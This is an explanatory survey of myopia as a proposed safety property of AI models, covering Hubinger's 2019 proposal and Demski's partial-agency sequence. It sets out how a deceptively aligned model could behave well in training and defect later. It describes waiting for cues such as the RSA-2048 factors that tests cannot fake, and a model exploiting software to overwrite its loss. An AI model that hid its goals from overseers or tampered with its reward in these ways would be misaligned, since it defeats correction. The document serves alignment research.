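# Myopia as a Verifiable Property of AI Models: Definitions, Objections and Later History, 2019 to 2026

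## What myopia means and which problem it was meant to solve

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, a myopic agent is one that focuses on its current task and gives no weight to some consequences of its actions, usually the later ones. Engineers mostly regard myopia as a defect, but from 2019 some alignment researchers wanted models to be myopic, because a model that gives no weight to the future has no motive to behave well during training in order to do something else afterwards. They also hoped that people could check for myopia by examining a model's internals. Whether either hope is justified depends on what "myopia" means, and researchers have used the word for several different things.

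### Training by reward and by imitation

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, sets them by repeatedly running the model, scoring its output and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score.

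In reinforcement learning the score is a reward. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes how an agent receives it. At each time step the agent gets a description of its situation and picks an action, and one step later it gets a number, the reward, together with a new situation. In chess the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. The agent's goal is to maximize the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all rewards until the episode ends. An episode is one run of the task, such as a game or a trip through a maze, and each episode begins independently of how the last one ended.

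If a task never ends, the sum of its rewards can be infinite. Sutton and Barto therefore usually give later rewards less weight, so that the return becomes R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. They call γ the discount rate, and they call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic" because only R₁ is left in its return. (In economics, by contrast, a discount rate of zero means that the future counts in full.) A myopic agent loses nothing as long as its actions affect only the immediate reward. If they also affect later rewards, it may take a small reward now and miss larger ones.

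Imitation training scores a model on how closely its output matches what a demonstrator did. Language models are first trained this way, to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Each prediction is scored against its own target, and no reward accumulates over time.

### How training could produce an optimizer

Much of the vocabulary used below comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal mechanism and can't be settled from behavior alone. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.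 Gradient descent is an optimizer, and the network it produces may or may not be one. If the network is one, it is called a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, a term the paper coined.

Why would training produce such a thing? Part of the argument concerns where the work is cheapest to do. Suppose that training has an amount P of optimization power to spend, and that the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Power that goes into tuning fixed responses has to stretch over all N. Power x that the model exerts while running goes entirely into the situation at hand, though training must first spend f(x) on building a model that can do this. Each situation then receives

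(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks and search inside the model becomes the better option. A preference for compact models also favors search, since a general maze solver is a shorter program than a list of every turn in one very long maze. Hubinger and colleagues presented the formula as a toy model with questionable simplifications. They were certain that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous learned optimizers.

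The danger lies in the learned objective. Training scores only outputs, so it can't distinguish between objectives that produce the same outputs in the training situations. Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may navigate skillfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

### Deceptive alignment

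A single test on blue doors is enough to expose an agent that chases red objects. Hubinger and colleagues worried more about a learned optimizer that understands its training well enough to pass such tests on purpose. Its objective differs from the one training rewards, but it has worked out that a bad score would lead training to change that objective, so it behaves well for the time being. They named this "deceptive alignment", and they use "defection" for the later switch to pursuing its own objective.

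"Risks from Learned Optimization" proposes three conditions for deceptive alignment, and myopia is relevant to the first. First, the model must have an objective that extends across parameter updates, meaning that it cares about what happens after training next changes it. Otherwise it has no reason to influence the updates and simply pursues its own objective from the start. Second, the model must have some understanding that it is being selected, and for what. If it sees no connection between its current behavior and its later prospects, it will sacrifice nothing. Third, it must expect the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because it can stop training. If the threat is permanent, good behavior never brings the model a later benefit, so it will either always defect or never defect.

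Their worked example uses a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and parameters are updated only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B during training, an update changes its objective to reaching A, so it visits B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its original objective and can visit B in each of the remaining three.

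The example reduces to two periods, training and afterwards. Let γ be the weight that the agent puts on the second.

| Choice during training | Visits to B in training | Visits to B afterwards | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect (go to B) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperate (go to A) | 0 | 3 | 3γ |

The agent does better by cooperating whenever γ is greater than 1/3. At γ = 0, cooperating is worth 0 to the agent and going straight to B is worth 1, so it goes straight to B. It still has the wrong objective, but it acts on that objective openly during training, where the next update can correct it.

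The period that matters runs until the next parameter update, which can be more than one step away. If updates come only between episodes, an agent that plans carefully across a whole episode but cares about nothing beyond it also lacks the motive to deceive. The motive also doesn't depend on knowing exactly when training stops. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a far-sighted agent on the same grid that cannot tell which run it is in does best by going to B with some fixed probability.

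### A discount rate, a training method and a way of reasoning

People use "myopic" to describe three different things. The first is a discount rate of zero (γ = 0), a setting in the formula for the return that the programmer chooses and anyone can look up in the training code. The second, myopic training, is broader and includes any training that rewards each step or episode only for its own result. Reinforcement learning with γ = 0 qualifies, as does ordinary imitation, and so does training that looks ahead within an episode but treats episodes as independent. A model trained this way can still do long-term work, because an overseer can reward a step today for how useful it is likely to be next year. The third, myopic cognition, means that the finished model's reasoning ignores some consequences of its choices when it chooses.

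The grid shows why we can't infer myopic cognition from myopic training. Training there scores each run separately, so it is fully myopic across episodes, but the deceptive agent still plans across all five runs. That agent gets the maximum score in both training runs, and so does an agent that only wants to reach A in the current run, so an update based only on the scores cannot select for one over the other.

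### Testing and inspection

More testing does not obviously help. *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2019) distinguishes behavioral properties, which concern what a model does, from mechanistic properties, which concern how it computes what it does. Verifying a behavioral property requires testing every input, but one might verify a mechanistic property just by inspecting the model.

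Nobody can test a model of interest on every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different hundred-word prompts. Testing a sample is good enough for many purposes, since random faults will show up in the sample about as often as they do elsewhere. But a deceptive model's faults are not random. It defects when it sees evidence that training is over, and testers can't fake some of that evidence. One cue that Hubinger and colleagues list is the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. A model that waits to see those factors before it defects will pass any test that people can write until someone finds them.

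Hubinger's post of August 2019 proposed looking for myopia inside a model, because deceptive alignment requires that the model have "something to gain from cooperating now and then defecting later", and a myopic agent does not. But Hubinger and colleagues conceded in the same year that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, was too limited, and the definition of an optimizer too loose, to tell easily whether a given network was an optimizer, let alone a myopic one.

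A myopic model is also only as safe as the task it pursues. One favored task was to imitate HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the same machine, so each copy of the person can consult further copies without end. A model that imitates HCH should keep the person's judgment while being far more capable than one person, provided that it tries to match each answer individually and does not change its answers to make later ones easier to match.

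### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

The two-period table assumes that the agent knows what its choice leads to. Philosophers disagree about what should count as a result of a choice, and their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to decision theory in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

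Causal decision theory tells the agent to choose the act with the best effects. Whether or not the money is already in the box, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent should take both. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity to maximize as E[U | do(D = d)]. This is the expected utility when an outside intervention sets the decision, cutting the link between the act and whatever the predictor knew about the agent. People who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists reply that the problem is unusual in rewarding irrationality, and some add that it would be rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition beforehand even though the act itself is irrational.

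Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, which means maximizing the conditional expectation E[U | D = d]. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. The theory looks worse when the evidence doesn't depend on anyone predicting the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent still gives up smoking there, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

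Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so the prediction reflects the same output, and the agent takes one box. For the same reason, it cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological twin, where a causal agent defects. The theory is also updateless, meaning that the agent picks the best policy, a rule from observations to actions, without first updating on what it has observed. Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the first statement of updateless decision theory, illustrates this with a coin toss. On heads, someone asks the agent for $100. On tails, the agent receives $10,000, but only if a predictor expects that it would have paid on heads. With a reliable predictor, a policy of paying is worth $4,950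 on average, so the updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, when paying can only lose it money. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that the theory sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another.

MacDermott and colleagues observe that AI systems, unlike people, may often meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors, since others can duplicate or inspect a model's weights. A model's own earlier and later runs are nearly copies of it. If the model reasons causally and cares only about the present, the two-period table applies unchanged. If it reasons evidentially or functionally, it may treat its own choice as settling what its other runs choose, and a model that benefits from restraint in its earlier runs then has a present reason to show restraint itself. Lonely causal decision theory, proposed in August 2021, was an attempt to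 rule out that kind of reasoning.

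## August 2019: the proposal to verify myopia inside a model

In a post written as evhub, Hubinger proposed verifying myopia inside a model, but discussed myopia in only one paragraph, near the end. Most of the post is about the broader question of what an overseer who can't test a model on every input could look for inside it to rule out disaster on the untested ones.

### What makes a model acceptable

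The question goes back to Christiano, who wanted guarantees about a model's worst behavior as well as its average behavior. Christiano suggested training the model against an adversary that hunts for inputs on which it misbehaves, and penalizing it for each one. An adversary can't produce an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048, but it can describe one. In *relaxed* adversarial training a description is enough, and an overseer estimates what the model would do if such an input came up. Hubinger worked this out in a follow-up post of September 2019, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, where the penalty is the largest value, over all descriptions α, of

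P(α) × P(unacceptable behavior | α).

Here P(α) is the probability that an input fitting the description appears after deployment. The overseer is "amplified", which in the simplest version means that the overseer is a person who can consult the model while judging it.

This approach requires a definition of acceptable behavior, and Christiano set two conditions for that definition. First, people should be able to be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behavior at all times should not make a hard problem much harder. The standard is lower than good performance, since a model can make an honest mistake or fail to do anything interesting and still behave acceptably.

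Hubinger added that an amplified overseer must be able to verify that a model is acceptable, and that training must be able to find such a model, both without too much difficulty. Christiano's condition about difficulty concerns the choice of acceptable actions, while Hubinger's additions concern whole models and may be much harder to meet. For example, it is easy for a model to leave an off switch alone, but hard to find a network that would do so in every situation and to show that it would.

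### Act-based corrigibility

Hubinger looked for a suitable property among the forms of corrigibility, which roughly means an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Christiano favored an act-based form, in which the agent respects people's short-term preferences, including their preferences about how to modify it. He argued that such an agent would try to become more corrigible because people would prefer that. A model would then only have to start out close enough to the target, and it would help correct its remaining errors.

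An overseer can't inspect a model for this property without knowing how it would be implemented inside the model. Hubinger's best guess was that the model learns about people's preferences as facts about the world and has an objective that points to those facts. This is fragile, because a model whose objective points to something slightly different will competently pursue the wrong thing. Pointing only to people's short-term preferences should help, because those include wanting such mistakes fixed.

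That requires an agent willing to revise its own starting assumptions about what people want. A person who trusts a doctor's beliefs about an illness more than their own would likewise adopt the doctor's. Hubinger expected most training to favor agents with this kind of trust, because it helps them correct their own biases.

Wei Dai doubted the idea was clear enough to use. In the comments, Dai asked for a definition of short-term preferences, a verifiable way for a model to learn them separately from long-term ones, and a reason to think serving them would be enough to avoid an existential catastrophe. If people fail to recognize a valuable resource, acquiring it won't be among their short-term preferences. They may also lose control without noticing, for instance when an argument from an AI changes their mind.

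Dai's worry about competition was even harder to answer. If other AI systems have a superhuman understanding of which short-term gains serve long-term goals, a system limited to its user's understanding will fall behind. Nobody in the thread answered these points. Replying to a separate question from Dai, Hubinger conceded that no existing definition of act-based corrigibility was satisfactory and said this was part of why he wrote the post.

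### Indifference as a stop-gradient

An agent with indifference corrigibility has no preference about whether people modify it or switch it off. Hubinger thought an overseer might be able to verify this by inspecting the model. He was assuming that any competitive model will be a learned optimizer and that it will search for plans using a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what would follow from each action. If a model doesn't search this way, there is no obvious place in it to look for indifference.

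Indifference would then be a stop-gradient in the world model, an analogy that Hubinger credits to Scott Garrabrant. In machine learning software, a stop-gradient lets a program use a quantity but keeps the optimizer from changing it to improve the score. An indifferent agent could likewise predict that someone is about to press the off switch and use that prediction, but it would never rank a plan higher or lower for changing the probability of the press.

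Hubinger argued that training may often produce agents with stop-gradients, because any agent with preferences about the world already needs one. Suppose that an agent believes there are three bottles of milk in the fridge and finds two. It could remove the mismatch by changing the belief or by buying a bottle. A sensible agent changes the belief, and buys milk only if it wants milk. It never changes the world just to make its world model accurate, so it has a stop-gradient on that path.

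The example shows that a one-way restriction can be natural. But training can be expected to produce this particular restriction because an agent with accurate beliefs gets more of what it wants, and the argument includes no similar reason to expect indifference to an off switch. Hjalmar Wijk made a related complaint in the comments, calling indifference "extremely fragile" and rare among possible agents, but allowed that examples like myopia, where the boundary seems less artificial, might change that intuition. The alignment researcher Abram Demski tended to agree that indifference was rare and hoped that studying myopia would lead to more natural notions of corrigibility.

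### The full safety case

Indifference to shutdown doesn't make a model safe, so Hubinger proposed using the same mechanism for myopia. The post defines a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question it has been given. This amounts to a stop-gradient around everything outside the question. The agent may know that its answer will affect next week's events, but it doesn't consider them when searching for an answer.

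Myopia is one part of a larger argument, and each part is meant to rule out a different way a model with a high training score could still be dangerous.

| Danger | What is meant to exclude it |
|---|---|
| The task does harm even when the model performs it as intended | The choice of task |
| The model has the wrong objective and acts on it openly | Adversarial training |
| The model has the wrong objective and hides it during training | Verified myopia |
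| The model is myopic, but its own search produces a policy that is not | A verified constraint on that search |

Hubinger suggested training the model to approximate a person who can consult the model, a task that is meant to lead towards HCH. The safety of this task is a premise of the argument, and myopia does not establish it. Myopia also does not give the model the right objective, so adversarial training still has to find the situations that expose a wrong one.

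Adversarial training in turn relies on myopia, because testing works well only when a model isn't hiding its faults. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* includes a simple calculation for the easy case, in which faults occur randomly and independently. Suppose that a model gets through n training steps without a fault, that deployment lasts m steps, and that every fault rate was equally likely at the outset. The chance of at least one fault in deployment is then m/(n + m + 1), or about 0.1% for a thousand steps after a million clean ones. The calculation doesn't work for a deceptive model, whose faults depend on whether it is in training or deployment. Verifying myopia is meant to rule out such models.

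The proposal therefore depends on whether an overseer can tell that a model is myopic. Good behavior is not enough to show this, and Hubinger warned in the comments that a competitive model could be "deceptively myopic rather than actually myopic". In the follow-up post, Hubinger wrote that the most critical condition was the existence of a model that is competitive, not too hard to find, and transparent enough for an overseer to become confident that it is acceptable. Nobody had good enough transparency methods in 2019, and Hubinger wrote that the approach had little chance of working without them.

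The follow-up makes the overseer's job somewhat easier. The check only has to work on the models that training actually produces at any stage, so it can fail on an accomplished deceiver if training never produces one. Hubinger sketched a procedure in which developers keep earlier versions of a model and use one they still trust to inspect later ones. If something looks wrong, they search the saved versions for the point where the problem began and retrain from just before it. Myopia suits this procedure because a model has to start caring about the future before it has any reason to deceive, and the overseer could catch the change at that stage.

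### Forwarding the guarantee

The last row of the table covers a problem that Hubinger called "forwarding the guarantee". Even if an overseer has verified that a model's search is myopic, the model may use that search to choose a policy (a general rule for acting) that plans far ahead. The follow-up gives the example of a model that runs its own learning procedure and picks the policy with the lowest expected error on the task. Low error doesn't guarantee that the policy is myopic, just as a high training score didn't guarantee that the model was. The problem arises even if the model's own objective is exactly right.

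Hubinger thought the problem could be solved if the model also preferred that every policy it produces respect the same stop-gradient. The overseer would then verify that any search over policies enforces this constraint. Such a preference can't come from the model's myopia. A model whose objective covers only the present question has no preference about what its policy does next month, so the designers would have to add the constraint. The model would also need some way to recognize myopia in the policies it considers, which is already the overseer's hardest task.

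Later work on corrigibility has tried to build the forwarding into the goal itself. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), an agent makes myopic predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent updates to itself without penalty. Those predictions determine its reward when it accepts the updates, so it loses no reward by accepting them. A modified version extends recursively to any new agents that the agent creates. Agents learned such goals and behaved as intended in two experiments, both in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The property passed on is the acceptance of updates, and myopia is only a tool for getting honest predictions.

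### One second, and the wrong shape

Demski's main objection was that a short horizon doesn't guarantee modest behavior. A system that cares only about the next second would still consume all the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it achieve its goal in the remaining half. People would have to make the window too short for anything like that to be possible, and Demski asked how short it would need to be.

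The objection doesn't challenge the claim that myopia removes the motive for deception, but if the agent is powerful enough, even one fault it doesn't hide is unacceptable. In Hubinger's argument, the task has to protect against such a fault, because seizing resources does little to help a model that only wants to match a person's answer to one question. Demski's example is therefore strongest as an objection to relying on a time limit alone while the model pursues an open-ended goal within it.

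Demski also distrusted the general strategy of changing a system's objective so that it has no motive to cause trouble. He thought it resembled boxing, the attempt to confine an AI system physically or digitally, because both require people to guess how something smarter than they are will approach an obstacle. The alignment researcher Alex Turner replied that some changes to an objective are much sturdier than others. If an agent grades possible futures before acting, rather than waiting to see its reward, then tampering with the reward signal stops being attractive, however clever the agent is. He compared boxing to putting traffic cones in front of a distant car and declaring that nobody could drive around them. By that standard, myopia looks sturdy against deception because it removes the motive, but much weaker against Demski's one-second agent, which still has one.

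Turner also objected that myopia "has the wrong shape". Turner saw deceptive alignment as one case of a general incentive to gain power. Overseers could target that incentive directly by verifying that a model penalizes itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. Turner expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would, though it might have the same problem with forwarding.

David Krueger pointed out that someone would have to choose how large the penalty should be relative to the value of the task. Turner thought this feasible, because designers need only a lower bound on how much more impact a catastrophe has than a reasonable plan, and a rough idea of how much a reasonable plan can achieve. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi handles the trade-off by ranking five separate utilities, with task reward last. Their weights are so far apart that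 no gain on a lower-ranked utility can make up for a loss on a higher one. One of the five penalizes impact using an extension of Attainable Utility Preservation, a method from Turner's line of work. Nayebi proved that an agent built this way is corrigible in the off-switch game, a standard model of whether an agent lets a person turn it off.

Hubinger replied to Turner that the effect of myopia depends on the training scheme. Myopia would be a large handicap for a model meant to learn human values and act on them, and a penalty on power might well be better in that case. But it makes a model more capable if the model learns to imitate a person who consults it.

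The model's answers affect what it will later have to predict, because the person reads them before replying and that reply is the model's next target. A non-myopic model that optimizes for long-run accuracy will try to make the person easier to predict, for example by answering every question with a blank. The person then gets no help, and the model can predict very accurately because its target is an unaided human rather than a human assisted by the model. A myopic model tries to match only the current reply, regardless of the effect on later ones, so the person gets real help, the targets improve, and training moves towards HCH.

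In this example, the model has to ignore its own influence on the answers it will later need to match. This restriction differs from a one-second limit. Demski liked the reply but suspected there was something subtle about the meaning of "myopic". By October he had a broader name for the phenomenon, "partial agency".

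## October 2019: partial agency and the first attempts at a definition

Demski used "partial agency" for optimizing through some channels of influence and not others, and "full agency" for the ideal of optimizing through all of them. He introduced the terms in *Partial Agency* (Abram Demski, posting as abramdemski, 2019), a sequence of six posts, most of them from the autumn of 2019. The sequence starts from Hubinger's idea of myopia. Demski suspected that myopia was the same as Garrabrant's stop-gradients and what he had been calling "directionality", and he thought each name suggested a different way to make the idea precise.

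### Stop-gradients, myopia and directionality

Demski's example of a stop-gradient comes from game theory. Write an agent's payoff as f(a, b), where a is the strategy that the agent uses and b is the strategy that the other players expect it to use. The second argument matters because the others act on their expectations. If they know the agent well, b will equal a, so an agent that optimized through both channels would choose a to maximize f(a, a). Game theorists usually look instead for a strategy a* that satisfies

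a* = argmaxₐ f(a, a*).

Here a* is the agent's best choice if the others' expectations stay fixed at a*. When every player chooses this way, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The agent optimizes the first argument, with a stop-gradient on the second.

The difference shows up in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that a crash costs each driver 10 points, that a driver who swerves alone loses 1 point to the other, and that nothing happens if both swerve. The opponent makes its best response to what it expects, which gives the agent these payoffs:

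| | Opponent expects a swerve, so goes straight | Opponent expects the agent to go straight, so swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | −1 | 0 |
| Agent goes straight | −10 | 1 |

The opponent's expectation is correct only in the top left and bottom right cells, and both are equilibria. An agent that optimizes through both channels compares these two cells and goes straight. An agent that takes expectations as given compares only the payoffs in its current column. If it starts in the left column, it keeps swerving because −1 is better than −10.

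The same behavior can be called myopic when the game is repeated. Suppose training rewards the agent in each round only for that round's payoff, and play starts in the top left cell. The agent loses 9 points in that round if it goes straight, so training discourages going straight. If the opponent would give way after three crashes, the agent would get 2 more points in every later round and recover the lost 27 points within 14 rounds. But training never counts those later gains towards the crashes that made them possible. Demski found this a strange way to train an agent whose opponents will learn its strategy, since it teaches the agent to play every round as if it were the only one.

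Directionality concerns beliefs. Training uses a loss function to score how far a predictor's predictions are from what happens. An optimizer could lower the loss by changing its predictions or by changing what happens. People want only the beliefs to change, as in Hubinger's example of the missing milk bottle. The loss function itself doesn't enforce this, so Demski asked how training optimizes in only one direction.

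### Why supervised learning does not reward manipulation

In supervised learning, which includes ordinary imitation, a model gets a series of questions x₁, x₂, … and training compares its outputs with recorded answers y₁, y₂, …. Suppose the model's output on x₁ can influence y₂. The model could then lower its total loss by answering x₁ slightly worse in a way that makes y₂ much easier to predict.

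According to *Partial Agency*, training has no particular tendency to reinforce such a trade. The update after the first example weakens whatever in the network produced the worse answer, and the update after the second strengthens whatever produced the accurate answer to x₂. The second update treats y₂ as fixed, so the part of the network that made y₂ easy gets no credit for doing so.

The manipulation could still persist if the same part of the network happens both to make y₂ easy and to exploit that. Demski thought this would be fragile because other parts can exploit it too. Suppose the manipulative pattern loses 1 unit of reinforcement on the first example, and the easy second example brings 5 units, which it shares with nine equally capable patterns. Its net change is −0.5, so it shrinks, while each of the other nine, which Demski compared to parasites, grows by 0.5. Over many updates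 the nine displace it and the manipulation stops, even though the network's total loss is then higher.

Parasites of this kind had already caused trouble in practice. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a later post in the sequence, describes learning systems made of small procedures, which John Holland began to investigate in the 1970s. A procedure that produced a good output received money and passed some back to the procedures that had activated it. Some procedures accumulated money by activating useful ones without contributing anything, and researchers found this hard to prevent. Demski was relying on parasites to damage manipulation as they had damaged useful learning in Holland's systems.

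Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, offered a simpler explanation in the comments. Learning algorithms usually treat their examples as independent samples, so they can't take account of one example's influence on the next. Demski agreed at first but then found the same effect in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its past accuracy and doesn't treat observations as independent. Suppose the leading hypothesis gives up some accuracy to make future data more predictable. A rival with little weight can predict the easier data without giving up any accuracy, so it gains weight until the leading hypothesis can no longer control the output. Shah replied that he had meant independence only as an especially clean case.

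Reinforcement learning is different because it explicitly tracks how actions affect later rewards. It can therefore reinforce giving up reward now for more later, at least within an episode.

Demski did not think this argument about myopic training ruled out a learned optimizer whose own reasoning is far-sighted. A learned optimizer is one coherent structure, so it may receive all the reinforcement for its plans, and few other parts of the network would have enough information to exploit those plans. It may also answer myopically on every training example while having values that are not myopic at all.

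### The partial agency paradox

Demski had previously assumed that capable agents tend towards full agency in the long run, and that attempts to engineer anything less would probably fail. Alignment researchers were trying to remove barriers to full agency when they wanted an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem or cooperate with its twin, and to add barriers when they wanted it to leave its off switch alone.

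His approach changed when he noticed that partial agency is already common and that, for beliefs, it is exactly what people want. He called the puzzle of why so many agents are myopic the "partial agency paradox". A selection process such as training, evolution or a market may reward success through only some channels. But then it seems unable to detect or prevent the use of other channels, and an agent that does use them should eventually do better than the rest.

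His tentative answer was that selection processes produce partial agents by default, without anyone having to balance a full optimizer's incentives until it becomes indifferent to some channel. To learn anything, a system has to do roughly the same thing many times and get feedback each time, and that feedback mostly leaves out effects that carry over from one attempt to another. Tasks without clear episodes often have soft boundaries instead. With a discount rate below 1, for example, rewards far enough in the future count for so little that they are effectively in another episode.

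Shah was not optimistic about using this for safety. A model that can reason, and whose goal really is to maximize something over the whole future, could follow the same argument and notice the channels it had been ignoring. Shah also expected that most restrictions of this kind would either handicap a powerful system too much or not work. Demski answered that he claimed only that training can reward partial agency as long as "the rules of the game remain intact". He agreed that a very intelligent system produced by training might change the rules, as humans have done with evolution.

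### What a learner must assume about time

The claim that learning favors partial agency depends on how a learner decides which of its actions deserve credit for a reward. *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment as turning feedback into improvements in a strategy. This is easy for a predictor, since every prediction has its own target and moving towards the target is an improvement. It is harder for an agent that learns to act in an ongoing environment, which may take the critical action at time 12 and see the payoff at time 32, after many other actions. The agent also never finds out what reward a different action would have produced.

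The agent therefore needs some assumption that links rewards to actions. It could divide its experience into episodes and assume that each episode's rewards come only from actions within it. This works for chess, but an animal can't divide its life into unrelated parts. The agent could instead assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning roughly that the agent always gets back to the same situations, however badly it does. Mistakes in assigning credit then average out. Demski conceded that the real world may be ergodic, but only over a period so long that the heat death of the universe would come first.

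The remaining option is to learn a model. In actor-critic methods, a critic learns to estimate total future reward and an actor learns which actions to take. If the critic's estimate rises after the action at time 12, the actor can reinforce that action immediately. The critic has to be a partial agent, since it should fit its estimates to the rewards without influencing the rewards to match. A learner that plans far ahead may therefore need a component that doesn't try to influence future rewards.

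Demski had conjectured that no learning system leads to full agency, and he now saw a possible argument for this. He suggested that learning to act might always require a model, and that having a model might always bring some form of myopia. He called the idea "potentially crazy" and did not assign it a high probability.

The comments on *The Credit Assignment Problem* soon weakened the first half. One reader raised REINFORCE, an algorithm that reinforces actions according to the rewards that follow them and learns no model. Demski replied that the standard version relies on episodes, which are themselves a form of myopia. The reader then described a version without episodes, in which every reward reinforces all earlier actions, but older ones less strongly. An action that happens to precede an unavoidable punishment gets undeserved blame, but over time it should get about as much undeserved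 credit. Demski accepted this as a plausible counterexample, though he thought it might still require ergodicity.

Another commenter, Ofer, argued that evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best models in a population and vary them, would favor manipulation where gradient descent does not. Ofer imagined a parameter that doesn't affect a model's accuracy in the first round but, when large, makes the second round's data easier to predict. Models with a large value should then score better in the second round and spread. Demski pointed out that the easier data help the entire population, including models that did nothing to produce them. Ofer agreed and withdrew the argument in November 2019. But Demski's reply depends on the models sharing their data. If each model received only data shaped by its own predictions, only the manipulating model would benefit. Experiments were therefore needed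 to determine whether real training procedures reward influence across episodes.

### Two ways around the argument

Hubinger liked the idea of partial agency but doubted that training would reliably produce it. A full agent can behave myopically during training and be selected for it, either because its objective gives less weight to later rewards or because it is deceptive. Episode boundaries do not rule out such an agent. Hubinger added that full agency may be simpler for a network to implement, since ignoring particular channels is mathematically odd, and that training often favors simple solutions.

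Demski accepted the point about simplicity but thought a theory could set it aside by asking what happens with unlimited training. If manipulation lowers a model's score, training eventually eliminates manipulative models, however simple they are. This is a reasonable answer for models that give up accuracy on one training example to gain on another, but it doesn't help with deception, because a deceptive model, like the agent in the nine-square grid, gives up nothing that training measures.

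Wei Dai's objection was that supervised learning may not optimize in one direction even within a single example. Training might produce a learned optimizer that wants a low number in the memory location where the computer stores the loss. For a long time this model would give excellent answers, because that is the easiest way to get a low number. Once it understood its situation well enough, it might output a string that exploits a flaw in the surrounding software, take over the computer and overwrite the loss. It could also overwrite the stored answer so that its own output counts as correct. Such a model may have no interest in later examples at all, so it is myopic, but it changes the world to fit its prediction. (Dai credited Turner with first raising this concern, in a discussion of a different proposal.)

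Hubinger thought this possible but would have been very surprised to see it. In Hubinger's view, learned objectives tend to be simple, fast to compute and easy to express in terms of the model's inputs. Evolution, for example, gave animals an aversion to pain, which they can sense directly, rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which they would need a sophisticated picture of the world to represent. An objective about a memory location would be similarly hard to represent. Hubinger therefore expected a model with a simple learned objective to leave the loss alone, but thought a deceptive model might tamper with it for other reasons.

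Dai wasn't persuaded, and argued that if the training data are diverse enough, a simple substitute will sometimes lead to worse answers than caring about the recorded loss does, so a long enough training run might produce a model that cares about the recorded loss. Another commenter described how this could happen even to a model that starts out with the right goal, giving accurate answers. As the model learns about itself, it forms a concept of the memory location where the correct answer is stored, and learns that the contents of that location always match the correct answer. Its goal might then shift partly or wholly to matching those contents. Errors in the recorded answers would make this shift more likely during training, because wherever the record is wrong, matching it scores better than being right.

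Neither side had evidence about which objectives large networks learn. Demski intuitively agreed with Hubinger, but he accepted the conceptual point that stop-gradients, myopia and directionality were not the same thing after all, and that myopia was probably the weaker condition.

### Defining myopia

Demski proposed definitions in the fourth post, "Defining Myopia", on October 19, 2019. He first separated myopia from episodic structure, which he had earlier conflated with it. An episodic system forgets everything between episodes, whereas a myopic system doesn't look ahead. A myopic system can still remember the past. For example, someone who predicts a sequence one item at a time can use all the earlier items and still aim only at getting the next one right.

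The narrowest definition is "absolute" myopia, in which each action aims only at the next reward. To cover more cases, Demski introduced generalized objectives, in which a weight fₙ(i) specifies how much decision n should value reward i. Under absolute myopia, fₙ(i) is 1 when i = n and 0 otherwise. An objective counts as myopic if its weights cannot be written as a function of i alone, which means that different decisions value the same rewards differently.

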